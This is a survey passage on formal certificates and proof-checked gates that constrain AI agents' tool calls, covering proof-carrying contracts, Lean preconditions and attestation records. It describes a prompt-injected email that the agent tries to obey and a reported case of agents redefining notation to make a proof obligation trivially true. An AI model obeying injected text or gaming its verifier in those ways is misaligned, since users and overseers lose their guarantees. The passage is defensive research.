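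The certificates are based on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about systems of linear inequalities. It says that a system has no solution exactly when some multiples of its inequalities add up to a contradiction. The list of multipliers is therefore a short proof that the system has no solution. The conditions on values in the road example are linear inequalities. A certificate for a claim about all rules has one number for each state, as before. A certificate for a claim that some rule succeeds with at least a given probability has one non-negative number for each pair of a state and an action, which behaves like the expected number of times the agent takes that action in that state.

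The method assumes that the agent eventually succeeds or fails whichever rule it follows. "Wait" violates this assumption because it is a loop, and a standard preprocessing step removes such loops first. In the road example, this step deletes "wait" when the claim concerns the best achievable probability. The certificate for "some rule reaches the goal with probability at least 0.95" can then assign 1 to the long road and 0 to the short road. The checker confirms that the agent leaves the start no more often than it is there, and that 1 · 0.99 is at least 0.95.

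Funke and colleagues proved that if one keeps only the states and actions with positive numbers and sends everything else to failure, the remaining subsystem still meets the claimed bound. Here the subsystem consists of the start and the long road, so the claim doesn't depend on the short road, and an explanation of the result can start from that fact. The subsystem alone is a poor certificate, because checking its success probability is as hard as checking the original model's.

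Finding the smallest such subsystem is NP-complete even for models without choices or loops, so there is probably no fast general method. Funke and colleagues also tried a heuristic, which solves a series of linear optimisation problems and pushes small numbers towards zero. On two communication protocols modelled as Markov decision processes, the larger with 36,850 states, the heuristic always took less than five minutes. The exact method reached its 30-minute limit on all but one group of tests, and the heuristic's subsystems were mostly as small as the best the exact method had found by then. For claims about every decision rule, though, the subsystem grew towards the whole model as the claimed probability approached the true one, so there may be no small subsystem that justifies such a claim.

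### Proving that no plan exists, or no cheaper one

In classical planning, a state is a set of true facts, and each action has preconditions and definite effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. A plan is its own certificate, since a checker can carry out the steps and see whether they reach the goal. But if an agent reports that a task is impossible, there is no plan to check. The organisers of the first competition for planners that detect unsolvable tasks had no general way to verify such reports, so they discouraged guessing by disqualifying a planner from any problem domain in which it wrongly called a task unsolvable.

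In *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017) use an inductive invariant to certify that a planning task is unsolvable. An inductive invariant is a set of states that no action leads out of and that contains the initial state but no goal state. If such a set exists, the task has no plan. The converse also holds, because the set of all reachable states in an unsolvable task meets these conditions.

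That set may be enormous, so the certificate describes it with a logical formula. Suppose the agent needs a voucher to book a room, and the hotel issues vouchers only to guests who have booked. The formula "no voucher and no booking" is a certificate. If the task has 40 other yes-or-no facts, the formula covers about a trillion states, but the checker needs only a few comparisons for each action. Eriksson and colleagues proved that for several common types of formula, checking time grows only polynomially with the size of the certificate and the task. In their experiments, checking took a lot of computation but was feasible, and they judged the extra computation needed to produce certificates tolerable.

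Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, note that certificates of unsolvability or optimality can be exponentially long in the worst case. If short certificates always existed, the complexity classes NP and PSPACE would be equal, which most computer scientists believe is false. The certificates of Eriksson and colleagues can still be short for large classes of tasks. Wang and Abdulaziz study tasks whose actions take time and may overlap. They translate a task into a form that an existing model checker can handle, so a certificate for the translated task proves the original unsolvable only if the translation is correct.

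To prove that a plan is optimal, one must prove that no cheaper plan exists. If the agent's plan costs 900 euros, one of the two approaches in Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023), *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*, restricts the task to plans that cost less and certifies that the restricted task is unsolvable. Mugdan and colleagues proved both approaches sound and complete. They found that checking adds overhead but remains feasible, and every certificate in their experiments passed.

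*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) includes the cost in the invariant. In the earlier hotel example, where no qualifying room costs less than 180 euros a night, the invariant could be "spending is at least 180 euros times the number of nights booked". It holds at the start, when both numbers are zero, and every booking preserves it. In any goal state, five nights are booked, so the invariant implies that spending is at least 900 euros. The certificate contains a formal proof of each of these three facts, which together show that no plan costs less than 900 euros.

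None of this tells a user what prevents the goal from being reached. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) makes the same criticism of unsolvability certificates in general. The voucher formula is readable, but a formula with thousands of terms would not be.

### Certificates that a language model proposes

Since a check doesn't depend on where a certificate came from, even an unreliable source can propose a barrier or an invariant. Researchers have trained neural networks to propose them. A network learns a candidate function from sampled states, and a solver looks for a state that violates the conditions. Any violating state it finds is added to the training data for the next attempt.

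*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained network with a language model that writes the candidate as a formula and, where the system has controls, also proposes a decision rule. A program lists the conditions that the candidate must meet and tests them on sampled states to reject bad candidates quickly. It then passes most of the conditions to SMT solvers, programs that search for values that make a formula true, to look for a counterexample. If a solver finds one, the language model uses it to write another candidate. If a solver proves that none exists, the condition holds. Other conditions, including those the solvers can't settle, go to an AI agent that tries to prove them in Lean, a proof assistant with a small core that checks every step. The agent cannot change the statement it is trying to prove.

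In one example, a system with two variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed *B* = 1 − *x*₁² − *x*₂² along with a decision rule. *B* is at least 0.64 wherever the system can start. The nearest unsafe point is about 1.83 from the origin, so *B* is negative throughout the unsafe disc. SMT solvers confirmed both facts and that the rule respects the limits on the controls. The remaining condition, that *B* rises wherever it is zero, involves a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out after 30 seconds. On its third attempt, the Lean agent proved that *B* rises at a rate of at least 0.3 wherever *B* is zero.

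Cao and colleagues tested the method on 105 problems they had assembled. The problems cover both safety and stability. The certificate for stability is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls as the system approaches its resting point.

| Version of the method | From the literature (80) | Extended (11) | New (14) | All (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
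| SMT solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Full method | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

They also ran five earlier tools, several of them based on neural networks, on the 51 problems that at least one of them supports. Together, the earlier tools certified 19 under their own conditions, which sometimes allow a numerical tolerance or leave out a region around the resting point. Only 11 of these passed under the exact conditions. The new method certified 40 but missed two that an earlier tool had solved. Its designers chose the problems and ran the comparison, so an independent test could give a different margin.

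The accepted certificates also differ in how much the user has to take on trust. The 81 successes involved 296 conditions, and Lean's core checked proofs of only 43 of them. SMT solvers settled the other 253, and the user has to trust their results, so a bug in a solver could let a false certificate through.

A language model may not be necessary for simpler systems. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) compares language models with classical methods on control problems with linear equations. The models did better than textbook designs, but they could fit the certificate to the objective, while the textbook designs used standard certificates. Once a classical optimiser could also fit the certificate, most of the advantage disappeared. On a pursuit task, the optimiser came within 0.2% of one leading model.

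Language models have also begun to write proofs that such methods are sound. *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, an entry in a public archive of Isabelle proofs, formalises the certificates of Dold and colleagues. Three language models produced it, the last of them with little human guidance. Isabelle checks the proofs, but a person still has to confirm that the formal definitions match the original ones.

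### The need for a model, and the limits of scale

Every certificate in this family is a proof about a model that the papers take as given, such as the probabilities for the roads, the effects of each action or the equations of motion. Nobody has such a model for an agent that browses the web and negotiates with strangers, and the papers don't offer a way to get one.

The model has to be accurate only about what the certificate's claim concerns. A proof that spending stays within 2,000 euros needs an accurate model of the account and of the agent's access to it, but not of the hotels. Many certificates also tolerate some error. A start value of 0.95 still certifies the long road if the road's true success rate is 0.97 instead of 0.99. In the barrier example, *B* rises at a rate of at least 0.3 on the boundary, and a disturbance to the velocity can reduce that rate by at most twice the disturbance's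 size, so the certificate holds for any disturbance smaller than 0.15. Whether the real disturbances are that small has to be measured.

Scale is the harder problem. The certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues contain at least one number for every state, and an agent whose situation is described by 30 yes-or-no facts already has about a billion states, a hundred times the size at which their computations usually timed out. They leave methods that avoid listing every state to future work. Planning and control researchers use formulas instead, since one formula can cover a trillion states or infinitely many. This works when a short formula exists and someone finds it. Cao and colleagues built 14 new high-dimensional problems for their benchmark, meaning problems with five or more variables, and the full method certified only 8 of them.

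None of the decision rules in these experiments is a language model, which would be far harder to analyse. However, a certificate that covers all rules doesn't require analysing the agent. The proof that no rule crashes with a probability above 0.10 also applies to a language model that drives, provided that it can take only the three modelled actions.

Such a certificate has to allow for the worst rule, so the bound is 0.10 rather than the long road's 0.01. The car's owner can get the lower bound by removing the short road from the agent's options. With only the long road and "wait" available, the values 0.01 for the start, 1 for the crash and 0 for the goal prove that the car crashes with a probability of at most 0.01 under every rule. But then something has to stop the agent each time it tries to take the short road, which requires a check on single actions.

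## Proofs attached to single actions

The car's owner can ban the short road with a fixed rule, because that road is equally risky every time. Other actions are acceptable only in some situations. A 1,100-euro booking respects the family's 2,000-euro limit if the agent has committed 900 euros so far, but breaks it if the agent has committed 901. One way to handle such actions is to make the agent prove, before each tool call, that the call is acceptable now. Ciliberto and colleagues have worked out this approach in detail. Their full travel contract requires the agency's agent to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa within 30 days.

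### What the contract describes

The state records everything the contract depends on. For the trip, it holds the money committed, the hotels booked and their ratings, who has received the family's passport, the status of the visa and the time. If a limit depends on earlier calls, as a query budget does, the state also includes the relevant history.

The constraint, *C*, is a condition that every state must satisfy while the contract runs. For the trip it has three parts:

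- The agent has committed at most 2,000 euros, fees included.
- Nobody except the consulate has received the passport.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7.

The view is the part of the state that the agent can see. Here the agent sees all the records and messages but not the contents of the passport. Several states can produce the same view, so the agent may not know which state it is in.

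Each tool has a model of what a call to it may do. The model is a relation *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′), which is true if a call with input *i* that starts in state *s* may pass through state *s*′. It must cover intermediate states, errors, timeouts and other people's actions during the call, such as a hotel cancelling a room. For a tool that sends documents, the model includes states in which the recipient has received only part of the document, because a delivery that fails partway still discloses that part. The model must include every state that can occur, and it may also include states that never do.

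A program called the Airlock sits between the agent and the tools. It holds the passport and a 300-euro escrow, which goes to the agency if the agent completes the job and back to the family otherwise. The agent runs inside a sandbox and can affect things outside it only through the contract's tools. Both parties check the Airlock's software before they sign, so they don't need to trust whoever hosts it.

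### The statement the agent must prove

Suppose the agent sees view *v* and wants to call a tool with input *i*. The obligation says that two things are true of every state *s* that satisfies *C* and would produce the view *v*:

1. The model covers the call, meaning that *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) is true for at least one *s*′.
2. Every *s*′ for which *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) is true satisfies *C*.

In symbols, with *s* ranging over the states in which the contract is running:

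∀*s*: (View(*s*) = *v* ∧ *C*(*s*)) → (∃*s*′: *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′)) ∧ (∀*s*′: *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) → *C*(*s*′))

Condition 1 is needed because, if the model had no outcomes for some call, "every outcome satisfies *C*" would be trivially true, and the agent could make the call without any guarantee about its effects. Condition 1 also lets the contract's writers add preconditions. The model of the tool that pays out the escrow has no outcomes unless the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, so the agent can collect the agency's 300 euros only by proving that it has finished the job.

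Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros for the first night and wants to book a hotel with a rating of 8 for the second. In the travel contract, the amount *q* in a booking call caps everything the hotel can charge, including fees. After the call, the committed total either stays at 900 or rises to 900 + *q*. The agent must prove that 900 + *q* ≤ 2,000, so any amount up to 1,100 euros passes. It must also prove that the recorded rating is at least 7 and that the booking does not send the passport to any new recipient, both of which are easy to show.

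The total counts commitments, not receipts, for the same reason that the earlier invariant had to include committed money. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a payment routine in which the Airlock records each amount before requesting the payment instruction from the payment provider.

To see why the obligation refers to every outcome, suppose instead that the amount in the call does not cap the fees, and that the booking site adds a fee of 0 to 3% of the price.

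| Price | Total with no fee | Total with a 3% fee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,080 euros | 1,980.00 | 2,012.40 | Blocked |
| 1,060 euros | 1,960.00 | 1,991.80 | Allowed |

The 1,080-euro booking might well stay within the limit, but the model includes an outcome that exceeds it, so the obligation is false and has no proof. The highest price that passes is 1,067.96 euros. A rule that compared the listed price with the remaining 1,100 euros would have allowed the booking.

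Hidden information has a similar effect. If the agent could see only that the committed total was between 900 and 950 euros, its proof would have to hold for a total of 950 euros. The 1,060-euro booking could then bring the total to 2,041.80 euros, so the Airlock would block it even if the true committed total was 900.

### Proofs that stay valid while the agent works

A language model takes time to write a proof, and the state can change in the meantime. Between the agent's calls, the Airlock repeatedly runs its own routine, called control, which waits, corrects a problem or closes the contract. With each request, the agent states the maximum number of control steps, *n*, that its proof allows for. The delayed obligation requires the call to be acceptable in every state reachable within *n* control steps from any state the agent cannot rule out.

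Suppose the family also forbids bookings after 18:00. The agent's view shows 17:50, a control step takes at most two minutes, and a booking takes at most one. With *n* = 4, the booking starts by 17:58 and ends by 17:59, so the obligation is true. With *n* = 5, the booking could end at 18:01, so the obligation is false. A larger *n* gives the agent more time to find a proof but makes the statement harder to satisfy.

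The Airlock works in a loop:

1. It reads the state and publishes a numbered view.
2. The agent sends a request that names a tool, an input, the view on which it relied and the number *n*, together with a proof.
3. The Airlock writes out the obligation for this request itself, from the contract and the recorded view. It checks the proof in a separate process while control continues.
4. If the proof is correct, no more than *n* control steps have passed since that view and no other call has run, the Airlock makes the call once. If the proof is wrong, it makes no call and returns an error message, and the agent can correct the proof or change its plan.
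5. The Airlock runs another control step, reads the state again and returns to the start.

In step 3, as in Necula's proof-carrying code, the receiver, not the supplier, decides which statement needs a proof. This is difficult because the meaning of a formal statement depends on the notation in force. A request could include a definition that turns the written obligation into "True", and a proof of "True" would then pass. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents exploited this kind of change in a system for submitting Lean proofs. They address this by building the obligation directly in the internal language of Lean's core, where the agent's notation has no effect.

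In the scripted session, the agent downloads an email that tells it to send the passport to an unknown address. The agent tries to obey, but the Airlock blocks the call because the address isn't on the list of approved recipients, so the Airlock doesn't need to detect that the email was an attack. The agent also asks for a second opinion on its partner hotel, which received a rating of 5, but the Airlock returns the stored first rating. When the agent tries to collect its payment before the visa arrives, that call fails too.

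### Why the constraint always holds

Theorem 1 in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* says that *C* holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. It rests on four assumptions:

- **A1, sound checking.** If the checker accepts a proof, the statement is true.
- **A2, coverage.** The tool models include every state that can occur during a call or a control step.
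- **A3, initialization and control.** Control starts the contract only in a state that satisfies *C*, and each later control step preserves *C*.
- **A4, execution integrity.** The Airlock runs the loop as described, so each call matches the request whose proof it checked, and operations follow one another without gaps.

The proof is by induction on the operations. By A3, the first state satisfies *C*. Suppose an operation starts in a state that satisfies *C*. If it is a control step, every state in its model satisfies *C* by A3, and the model includes every state that occurs by A2. If it is a call by the agent, the Airlock accepted a proof of the call's obligation by A4, and the obligation is true by A1. The limit of *n* control steps ensures that the obligation covers the present state. Every state in the model therefore satisfies *C*, and by A2 so does every state that occurs. In either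 case, the next operation also starts in a state that satisfies *C*.

A3 can require some planning, because the world may move towards a violation while the agent does nothing. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a company that lets an agent run cloud computing jobs on a budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the budget is 100 euros, the jobs cost up to 2 euros a minute, stopping them takes up to 5 minutes and control checks the bill every 3 minutes. *C* must then include a reserve of 10 euros for the shutdown. If a check finds a bill of 84 euros, control can wait for the next check, because the bill will then be at most 90 euros and the reserve will still cover the shutdown. If the bill is above 84 euros, control must stop the jobs immediately. The agent cannot spend the reserve, because its proofs must show that its actions preserve it too.

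The theorem holds however the agent chooses its calls, so it covers a malicious agent as well as a careless one. But it depends on the sandbox. If the agent could delete a payment from the Airlock's records, for example, the state would change in a way that no tool model includes, and A2 would be false. A2 also looks like the hardest assumption to establish in general, because someone has to work out everything a hotel's website might do during a call.

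Ciliberto and colleagues have published a Lean-checked version of their definitions and proofs. The theorem concerns the recorded state. If the agent had the family's card number and paid a hotel directly, the record would still satisfy *C* but would no longer match what the family had spent. Protecting the family's actual money also requires the record to match the world (fidelity) and the clauses to capture what the family wanted (adequacy). The theorem guarantees safety but not liveness, so the family may still not get its trip.

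### Certifying a whole plan first

Yanglet and colleagues propose to certify a complete trace before any of it runs. They separate three roles. A generator, such as a language model, proposes a trace with its intended steps, evidence and approvals. A certifier issues a certificate, rejects the trace, or passes it to a stronger certifier or a human reviewer. An executor runs only certified traces. The generator may supply evidence but must not certify its own proposal, because a fluent explanation of why a plan is allowed does not show that the plan is allowed.

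Their argument uses four axioms:

1. The authorization rules divide all possible traces into permissible and impermissible ones.
2. Certification is sound, so every certified trace is permissible.
3. The executor runs a trace only if it has a certificate.
4. What happens during execution conforms to the certified proposal, or the executor halts, rolls back or asks for help before anything irreversible happens. A trace that conforms to a permissible proposal is itself permissible.

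Axioms 2 and 3 imply the first theorem, that every trace the executor accepts is permissible. Adding axiom 4 gives the second theorem, that every trace that actually occurs is permissible. Both proofs take only a few lines, so any difficulty in building such a system lies in making the axioms true.

Axiom 4 is hard to satisfy for an agent that has to react to what it finds. When the travel agent writes its plan, it doesn't know the hotels' ratings or which rooms will be free. Its proposal would have to cover every possible answer, or it would have to submit a new proposal after each answer, which is close to checking each call separately. Proof-carrying contracts avoid this because each proof covers only the next call, and the agent can change its plan after every result.

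Yanglet and colleagues accept a wider range of evidence than formal proofs. In one of their examples, an agent proposes a correctly written payment, but the recipient's account details have changed, the approval is out of date or the credential was issued for a different transaction. A certificate for such a payment might combine a rule check with a human approval and a signed record. They offer a framework and a research agenda rather than a tested system.

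### Preconditions checked in Lean

A simpler design gives each action a precondition that a program can evaluate, so nobody has to search for a proof. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, defines an action certificate in Lean that contains the action and its arguments, the states before and after, a precondition, and a postcondition. It also contains proofs that both conditions held and that running the action in the first state produces the second. A trajectory certificate is a list of action certificates in which each action starts from the state where the previous one ended.

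The language model only proposes actions. A small Lean program tests the precondition, runs the action if the test succeeds, and then tests the postcondition. Because the postcondition is tested after the action runs, only the precondition can prevent an irreversible mistake.

Koomullil tested the gate on file operations in a sandbox, with GPT-5 as the agent and nine tools for tasks such as listing, moving and deleting files. The preconditions concerned a file's location, owner and age, and the number of deletions so far. The test compared the Lean gate with no gate and with a deny-list, which blocks commands that match forbidden text patterns. For each of the three, Koomullil inserted 18 adversarial proposals into 11 runs. The proposals included requests for a private key, deletions of other users' files and a series of six deletions where the limit was five. Another five runs contained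 six destructive actions that the rules permitted.

| Gate | Adversarial proposals blocked (of 18) | Permitted destructive actions blocked (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Deny-list | 5 | 0 |
| Lean preconditions | 12 | 0 |

The Lean gate blocked 67% of the adversarial proposals, missing the 95% target that Koomullil had registered in advance. Five of the six proposals it let through were the first five deletions in the series of six, which the limit allowed but the test counted as unsafe. The other moved a recently changed file, which the gate allowed because the precondition for moving files omitted age. The gate therefore blocked everything that its preconditions ruled out.

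Koomullil reports three departures from the plan or problems with it:

- The original plan was to hide malicious instructions in text that the agent would read. GPT-5 refused to act on more than 95% of them in a preliminary check, so Koomullil inserted the unsafe proposals directly. The results describe the gate alone and not how an agent under attack would behave.
- The test used five tasks instead of the planned 30, to save money and time.
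- The registered target counted every adversarial proposal, including the five deletions that broke no rule. Without those five, the gate blocked 12 of 13.

The test was also small. With zero of six actions wrongly blocked, the true rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Koomullil chose the tasks, preconditions and attacks, so a deny-list or a set of attacks written by someone else might give a different margin.

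### Rules that need no proof from the agent

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) also use Lean in *Agenra* to check each call without asking the agent for a proof. They first proved properties of the checking functions, then compiled those same functions into the monitor that runs alongside the agent.

In the main example, an agent is allowed to send the public part of a private report to Alice once. The application's rules require the text to come from a tool that removes the private fields, and the address to come from a particular directory. The agent refers to stored results by name, and the monitor looks up their contents and where they came from, so the agent cannot submit the full report while claiming it is the public part. The monitor marks the permitted send as used before the mail tool runs. A failed attempt still counts, because the application may not be able to confirm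 whether the message went out.

When permissions can be used up, widening one can block a legitimate task and allow a forbidden one. Suppose an agent may delete files A and B once each, and the monitor uses the first permission on its list that fits. The first permission covers B and the second covers A. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A, it now uses up the first permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time.

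Agenra therefore checks whether a revised set of rules still allows every sequence of calls that the old rules allowed. In a test on 51 revisions written by its designers, the checks certified all 21 that preserved the existing tasks and none of the 30 that broke one. They also certified a real revision from an open-source agent application, which raised a usage limit. A certificate does not show that the new rules are safe. For example, raising the limit on emails to Alice from one to two preserves every existing task but also allows a second email. The guarantees assume that calls run one at a time, and they also depend on the Python code that translates the rules and passes calls to Lean being correct.

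In December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a preview of AWS Greenlight, a commercial rule-checking service. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Staff approve the rules, and the service then checks each tool call against them from outside the agent. Agents have no access to tools or network destinations unless someone grants it.

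Greenlight uses mathematical reasoning mainly before the agent acts, to find rules that contradict one another and routes to resources that the agent shouldn't reach. Staff can also see which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked. If the service finds a sequence of calls that breaks a rule, it shows that sequence as a counterexample.

In ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, says that the service's mathematical logic leaves an agent no way to break a specified rule. He adds that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake (the exact figure is 37% if the errors are independent). Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* (2026) reports a more careful statement from another AWS speaker, Bice, that the proof holds only for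 the rules and the system that the customer has specified and modelled. Bice's version is the accurate one, because a language model translates ordinary language into the formal rules, and a mistranslation that the staff don't notice would be enforced just as strictly as a correct rule.

### When no proof arrives in time

The main objection to requiring a proof for each call is that the agent may fail to find one for a safe action. The hotel may sell its last room while the agent is still working, or the permitted number of control steps may run out. The family then has no room, even though every clause of the contract still holds. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that no general procedure can decide every obligation their logic can express, and that an agent may not find an existing proof in time.

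They reply that many obligations should be easy to prove. In the travel contract, for example, the budget clause reduces to one inequality, and Lean's built-in automation can do the arithmetic. For harder obligations, a tool's designers can prove general facts about it once, such as the most a payment can cost, and agents can reuse them in later proofs. An agent can also pass the work to a specialised theorem prover.

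They also argue that fixed rules block safe actions too. A rule that caps each of the three nights at 600 euros keeps the trip within 2,000 euros, but it blocks a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which would total only 1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, given the same view and tool models, any rule that permits only safe calls permits only calls whose obligations are true. A proof that the rule is safe also provides a proof of the obligation for each call it permits. With that proof, the agent can do everything the rule would have allowed, and may be able to do more.

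This last reply is convincing for rules that someone has proved safe, but most organisations don't have such proofs. A company that replaced its ordinary rules with a proof requirement would get a stronger guarantee, but the requirement might block its agent more often. The reply also covers only which proofs exist, not how quickly an agent can find them.

The reply that most proofs are easy has a different weakness. If an obligation is just a comparison of two numbers, a program can make the comparison, and the agent's proof adds little. Amazon says an earlier AWS service checks rules such as "block all refunds above $1,000" in milliseconds. A proof from the agent is most useful when no program can decide the question in general, for example when the agent wants to run new code and the contract forbids that code from altering certain files. Proofs are also likely to be hardest to find in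 those cases.

Nobody has published measurements for proof-carrying contracts, so we don't know how much this matters in practice. The proofs in the scripted session are only sketches. Ciliberto and colleagues say an evaluation should measure how long agents take to find proofs, how many requests expire and what the whole system costs. It should also count completed tasks, so that a system that blocks everything doesn't look successful.

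None of the other designs has results from an independent test on real tasks. Koomullil and the designers of Agenra tested their own systems, mostly on cases they had written themselves, and their only example from real use was the change from the open-source application. The reports on Greenlight describe plans to use it. Delta Air Lines intends to check that agents follow airline policies, and the mortgage technology company LoanLogics wants to check its agents against thousands of lending rules.

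Whether blocking an action does harm also depends on the task. A family can usually wait a few minutes for a hotel room, but a fast-moving car cannot wait for a proof that braking is safe. A3 covers this case by requiring control to preserve the constraint without the agent's help. A contract for the car would therefore need a routine that can always bring it to a safe stop, and someone would have to prove that it works before the agent starts driving.

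## Evidence records, attestations and cryptographic certificates

A formal proof of an action's effects requires a model of every tool the agent can use. Many systems instead rely on evidence that is easier to produce, such as a signature, a report from a processor or a record of approvals. Their designers often call this evidence a "proof" too, although it may support a much weaker claim.

### Four claims that people call proof

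Suppose the travel agent asks to book a room for 900 euros and attaches a "proof". The attachment could support any of four claims:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| This agent sent the request | A digital signature made with the agent's key | Someone may have stolen the key, or a malicious email may have misled the agent |
| This software ran | A report that the processor signs, or a cryptographic proof of the computation | The software may have a bug or may have worked from false data |
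| This rule was evaluated | A signed record of the rule, its inputs and the result | The inputs may be out of date, or the agent may have done something other than what the record describes |
| This action satisfies the specification | A certificate that a sound checker accepts | The records may not match the world, and the specification may not capture what people wanted |

The first three claims can be true while the fourth is false. Suppose the records show 1,000 euros committed, so the budget rule adds 900 and returns "pass". A minute earlier, the agency booked a 200-euro airport transfer that the records don't yet include. The agent signed the request, the approved software ran and the rule returned "pass", but the actual total is 2,100 euros.

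Evidence for the second claim often comes from hardware. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, compute a digest of its code (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code), and sign the digest with a key built into the chip. A remote party who trusts the chip's maker can compare the signed digest with the digest of the approved program. The Linux Foundation's TRACE specification, from August 2026, concerns hardware-attested records.

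An approved program can still produce a wrong result from bad inputs. In *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, Ren (2026) calls this risk "wrong-but-attested" and tries to reduce it by combining attestation with proof. In Ren's system, a language model answers a question about a table by calling tools, and the software that runs the tools attests each result. The model then writes a proof of its answer in Lean. Lean accepts the proof only if it starts from attested results, which the model cannot forge. If the model finds no proof, the system gives no answer.

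This system correctly answered all 120 questions that had formal versions prepared in advance, while the same model with the same tools but no proofs answered 114 correctly. Ren also altered some tables to contradict facts the models might remember. The system always followed the altered table, whereas one of the two models, given tools but no proofs, did so in 80% to 90% of cases. Following the table was correct in this test, but it meant that the system issued valid proofs of claims that were false in the real world, because its evidence was false. When the models also had to translate the questions into formal statements, Claude Sonnet mistranslated 3.3% of them and Claude Opus 1.7%, and Lean cannot detect such errors.

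### Records of an approval

He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, propose a record for agents that change cloud systems, which they call a Justification Proof. It has five parts. For a request to shut down a server, they are:

1. **The change:** shut down this server.
2. **The context:** the server's traffic and owner, and the systems that depend on it, at the time of the decision.
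3. **The policy basis:** the rules that applied, with their versions.
4. **The risk assessment:** how dangerous the change is, and so how much approval it needs.
5. **The boundary:** the most that an approval can permit, for example shutting down this one server within five minutes, provided it has no traffic.

The infrastructure, not the agent, assembles this record. Several evaluators then examine it independently. Some check the rules, some check dependencies, one estimates the risk, one simulates the effects and one passes difficult cases to a person. In the prototype, a low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two kinds of evaluator, and a high-risk change needs four from at least three kinds. Some evaluators can veto changes to protected resources. After approval, a broker issues a temporary credential that permits only actions within the boundary. The system stores the whole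 history so that an auditor can re-examine the decision later.

A Justification Proof supports the third claim, that evaluators applied certain rules to certain inputs. It does not show that shutting down the server will do no harm, so it is not a proof in the logical sense. The temporary credential adds some assurance that the agent did only what the evaluators approved. He and Yu acknowledge that if the context is stale or incomplete, the record may accurately describe a decision that was made on the wrong basis. Using several evaluators helps less if they all rely on the same faulty data.

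He and Yu tested their prototype on 10,000 synthetic requests in a simulated cloud. The prototype blocked or escalated all 2,400 unsafe requests and took an average of 58 milliseconds per decision. Auditors could reconstruct 9,991 of the 10,000 decisions from the stored records. He and Yu wrote the unsafe requests and configured the rules, and they accept that a perfect score shows only that the software enforced its design in a controlled setting.

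For comparison, He and Yu tested a simpler system that checked the rules first but then let the agent act with its usual broad permissions. It allowed 336 unsafe requests, which they attribute to stale or missing information. However, 300 of the unsafe requests tried to reuse an approval for a different action, target or time, and by their figures the simpler system refused none of these. Those 300 would account for most of the 336, so the comparison is mainly evidence for narrow, temporary credentials.

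### Checking the agent's own account

A server can also ask an agent to explain a tool call and check the explanation against its own records. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) does this with a fixed form that accompanies each call. The agent states its purpose, the tool, the rules that permit the call, the expected effect, the risk, how uncertain it is and any untrusted text it used. The form also contains digests of the user's request, the rules and the contents of the call. The server compares the form with its record of what the user authorised, its list of tools, the current rules and the call itself. This comparison doesn't depend on whether the form gives the agent's real reasons, which language models often misreport.

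Suppose the family authorised a booking of up to 1,100 euros and the agent's call is for 900. The agent's stated maximum must lie between those figures. A stated maximum of 950 euros passes, but 850 fails because it is below the amount of the call, and 1,200 fails because it exceeds what the family authorised.

If a statement contradicts an important fact, the server denies the call. If information is missing or uncertain, or the tool is high-risk, the server sends the call to a person for review. Otherwise it allows the call. The server then compares this decision with those of its ordinary access controls and applies the strictest, so the agent cannot gain extra permission through a persuasive explanation. If a reviewer approves a call, the server must check the call against current facts again before acting.

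Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, 96 of which contained a contradiction that the server should deny. They also ran 48 such cases through software that turns accepted calls into drafts instead of executing them. In both tests they compared the full check with three weaker versions.

| What the server requires | Contradictions allowed (of 96) | Contradictions that became drafts (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
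| Any written reason | 60 | 48 |
| A correctly completed form | 55 | 44 |
| Agreement on tool, operation, target and amounts | 35 | 28 |
| The full check | 0 | 0 |

The full check also made the specified decision in the other 40 scenarios. It passed 232 further tests, which checked, for example, that adding a contradiction never made a decision more lenient. But the same rules determined both the correct decisions and the program's behaviour. As Zhu and Wang say, the perfect score measures whether the program follows its own rules. It doesn't show how well those rules would stop a real attacker.

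In another test, four language models filled in the form for 12 invented tasks, making 224 attempts. On the first attempt, the server's decision matched the expected one in 71 of 96 cases. After the models received feedback and tried again, the number fell to 66, because three cases improved and eight got worse. Two models succeeded on all 24 of their first attempts. A third succeeded on 7, mostly because it filled in the form incorrectly on the others, and the fourth failed on 8 because of problems with the service that hosted it. These errors led to unnecessary reviews and denials, but the server allowed none of the 64 attempts it should have denied.

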